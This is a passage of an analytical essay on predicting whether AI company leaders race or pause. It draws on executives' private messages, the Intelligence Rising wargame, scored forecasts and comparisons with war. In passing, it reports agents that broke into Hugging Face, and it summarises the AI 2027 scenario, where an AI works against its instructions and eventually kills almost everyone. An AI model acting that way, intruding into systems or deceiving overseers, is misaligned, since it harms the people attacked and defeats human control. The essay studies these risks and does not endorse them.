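Anything the executives publish may be meant for investors, regulators, recruits or rivals, so private messages from before a decision are better evidence. Musk's lawsuit made some of these public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk, reasoning like a player who expects the others to race. He said that probably nobody could stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

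In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who is now OpenAI's president, wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. These messages may not be representative, because they were written during a negotiation over who would run the company and selected by the parties to a lawsuit. But Sutskever and Brockman knew Altman and Musk well and were still unsure what the two men wanted.

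Some of the fears that heads of AI companies have stated would make them race harder. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman sees two ways AI could go very badly, which are that people could lose control of the future to AI or that power could become concentrated in one person or company. The first fear is a reason to slow down, but the second makes a rival's victory look like a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues called this enmity, and it makes players cut precautions. Amodei has a similar pair of fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he rejects a pause partly for that reason.

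He also thinks a careful company should stay near the front, because other companies copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers, and they copy a leading company more readily than a lagging one. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions, and the precautions are inadequate.

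A profit-seeking executive and one who believed in the Race to the Top would both try to build the best model. Forecasters therefore don't need to know which description fits Amodei to predict that Anthropic will keep building frontier models. The difference matters when safety would reduce profits. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him.

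Executives at the same company also disagree. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman both consider handing control to AI a "terrible idea", but differ on the risks and safeguards. They signed the November proposal together, so an outsider reading it would not have known about their differences.

### Whether incentives are enough

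We can explain most of what these companies do without considering their leaders' personalities. Five companies with very different founders have all kept building more capable models. Investors and employees reversed the one attempt to remove a leader. Anthropic weakened its pledge when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Selection also favours leaders who compete, because an executive who refused to would soon no longer be running a leading company.

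The argument that individual leaders matter rests on how differently the companies responded to the same event. If incentives explained everything, companies in the same market should have reacted alike. Every executive had read about the Hugging Face incident by September, and Amodei urged each company to act as if the incident had been its own. Anthropic then delayed pretraining and held back releases, while Google kept releasing models.

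But the companies had different incentives. Alberto wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Those were the two companies that paused. This resembles the pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leader waits while the laggard races, so a model that ignores personalities would have predicted much of what happened in autumn 2026. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, and its agents had not recently broken into another company.

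A better comparison would hold the company's position fixed and change the person in charge, as Jones and Olken did by studying leaders who died in office. No such change has happened at these five companies, apart from Altman's five days away. The next best test is to watch what the same person does when the company's position changes. If Google catches up and Anthropic still extends its delay because the security work is unfinished, conviction will look like the better explanation. Incentives will look like the better explanation if Anthropic starts pretraining as soon as its lead disappears.

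### Rehearsing the decisions

Researchers have also simulated the AI race with Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

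Teams playing AI companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation was difficult and usually came about when a government nationalised its companies or formed a partnership with them. Some teams agreed to slow down, but trust was hard to establish and deception was common. Teams often reached the final technology at about the same time. The losing side in a race sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying it.

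Some of this matches what happened in 2026. The companies have called for coordination and found little of it, and governments have reacted slowly. But OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without being ordered to, which no one would have expected from the games. The games are harder to compare with the two companies' internal priorities, most of which outsiders cannot see.

Role-playing worked well in Green's experiments, which compared each group's decision with a real one. The results of Intelligence Rising cannot yet be checked this way because the events in its games have not happened and may never happen. The designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes was to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The findings come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, although an independent person led the questioning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues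 also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so players will probably also struggle to imitate Elon Musk.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings that depend on what a small committee decides. A fictional company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against its instructions, while a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. An oversight committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI or slow down. In one ending, the committee carries on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control of AI, although a very small group ends up with enormous power.

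Both endings start from the same technology and the same competition, so the scenario evidently assumes that incentives did not settle the choice. It does not test this assumption, but it shows how much may depend on a close vote, which is hard to predict even for someone who knows the voters well.

Suppose the seven founders of Anthropic had to vote on a slowdown, and an analyst could predict each founder's vote with 90% accuracy, with mistakes that were independent of each other. If all seven voted the same way, the analyst would predict the majority correctly 99.7% of the time. If they split four to three, this would fall to about 74%, because one mistake about a founder in the majority would reverse the forecast unless a mistake about a founder in the minority cancelled it.

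### Forecasts with dates

People have made few forecasts of these decisions that anyone can score, and the ones below came without probabilities.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Trenches, June 2026 | Anthropic would never have to keep a pledge to slow down if all its rivals did, because one of them never would | The rivals did not all slow down, but Anthropic delayed training alone |
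| Musk, September 2026 | Research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold releases | Anthropic withheld releases and also delayed pretraining |
| Alberto, September 2026 | The slowdown that Amodei proposed would not happen | No joint slowdown, but one company slowed alone |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | It would need further pauses | Open |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining would start in January if the safety work was ready | Open |

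The first three forecasters were right that companies would not slow down together, but their reasoning did not account for a company that would accept a modest loss by itself. The last two forecasts come from the people who will make the decision, so they are closer to statements of intent than to predictions.

A forecaster using past frequencies would also have had trouble. Imagine someone at the end of June 2026 who knew of no leading company that had paused training for safety in the 43 months since the release of ChatGPT. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, Laplace's rule of succession, gives:

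chance of no pause in the next 5 months = (43 + 1) / (43 + 5 + 1) = about 90%

This leaves a 10% chance of a pause. OpenAI announced one within two months, so the forecast would have scored 0.81 on the squared-error measure used earlier, the same as an expert who had given the invasion of Ukraine a 10% chance. The forecaster could have done better by asking separately how likely a serious incident was and how a company would respond to one. But that would have required estimating the chance of an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which had no close precedent.

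### What carries over from war

Someone who calculates what a pause would do to Anthropic, and assumes that Amodei weighs it the same way, may be as wrong as the analysts who assumed that Putin shared their view of invading Ukraine. Most international crises end without war, and AI companies keep racing in most months. A forecaster who always predicts no change will therefore miss the decisions that matter most, which are a leader's decision to attack and a company's decision to stop.

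Secrecy is a greater obstacle to predicting AI companies' decisions than it was to predicting the invasion of Ukraine. Satellites photographed Russian troops for months beforehand, but outsiders can't observe a training run that way. OpenAI could restart one without outsiders noticing, and Anthropic's waiting period depends on its own distinction between safety work and capabilities work. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce this problem if they were free to report what they saw. They would also make promises easier to trust, and the difficulty of trusting promises is central to Powell's commitment problem.

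The experience of failed wars is less relevant to AI companies. A leader who has invaded a neighbour cannot undo the invasion, and the deaths give the leader a reason to continue. A company that pauses for a week can resume with little harm, so executives can experiment with restraint, which heads of state can seldom do in war. Some of the executives' decisions cannot be reversed, however, because a company cannot recall a model once its weights are public or stolen.

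Dictators also rarely face anything like the letter that OpenAI's employees signed. Staff, suppliers and investors can leave an AI company within days, and their interests are fairly easy to observe. This should make a company's behaviour more predictable than an autocrat's when those groups agree. Knowing their interests is less useful for prediction when a founder holds most of the votes and has enough money to wait.

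The head of an AI company decides several times a year whether to train, release or hold back a model, far more often than most heads of state face a serious crisis. Forecasters could therefore, in principle, learn an executive's habits more easily than students of war can learn a leader's. But the four pauses of 2026 all followed the attack on Hugging Face, so they are closer to one independent observation than to four. Conditions also change quickly. An analyst who concluded from Anthropic's decision in February that the company would not slow down without a large lead would have been wrong by November.
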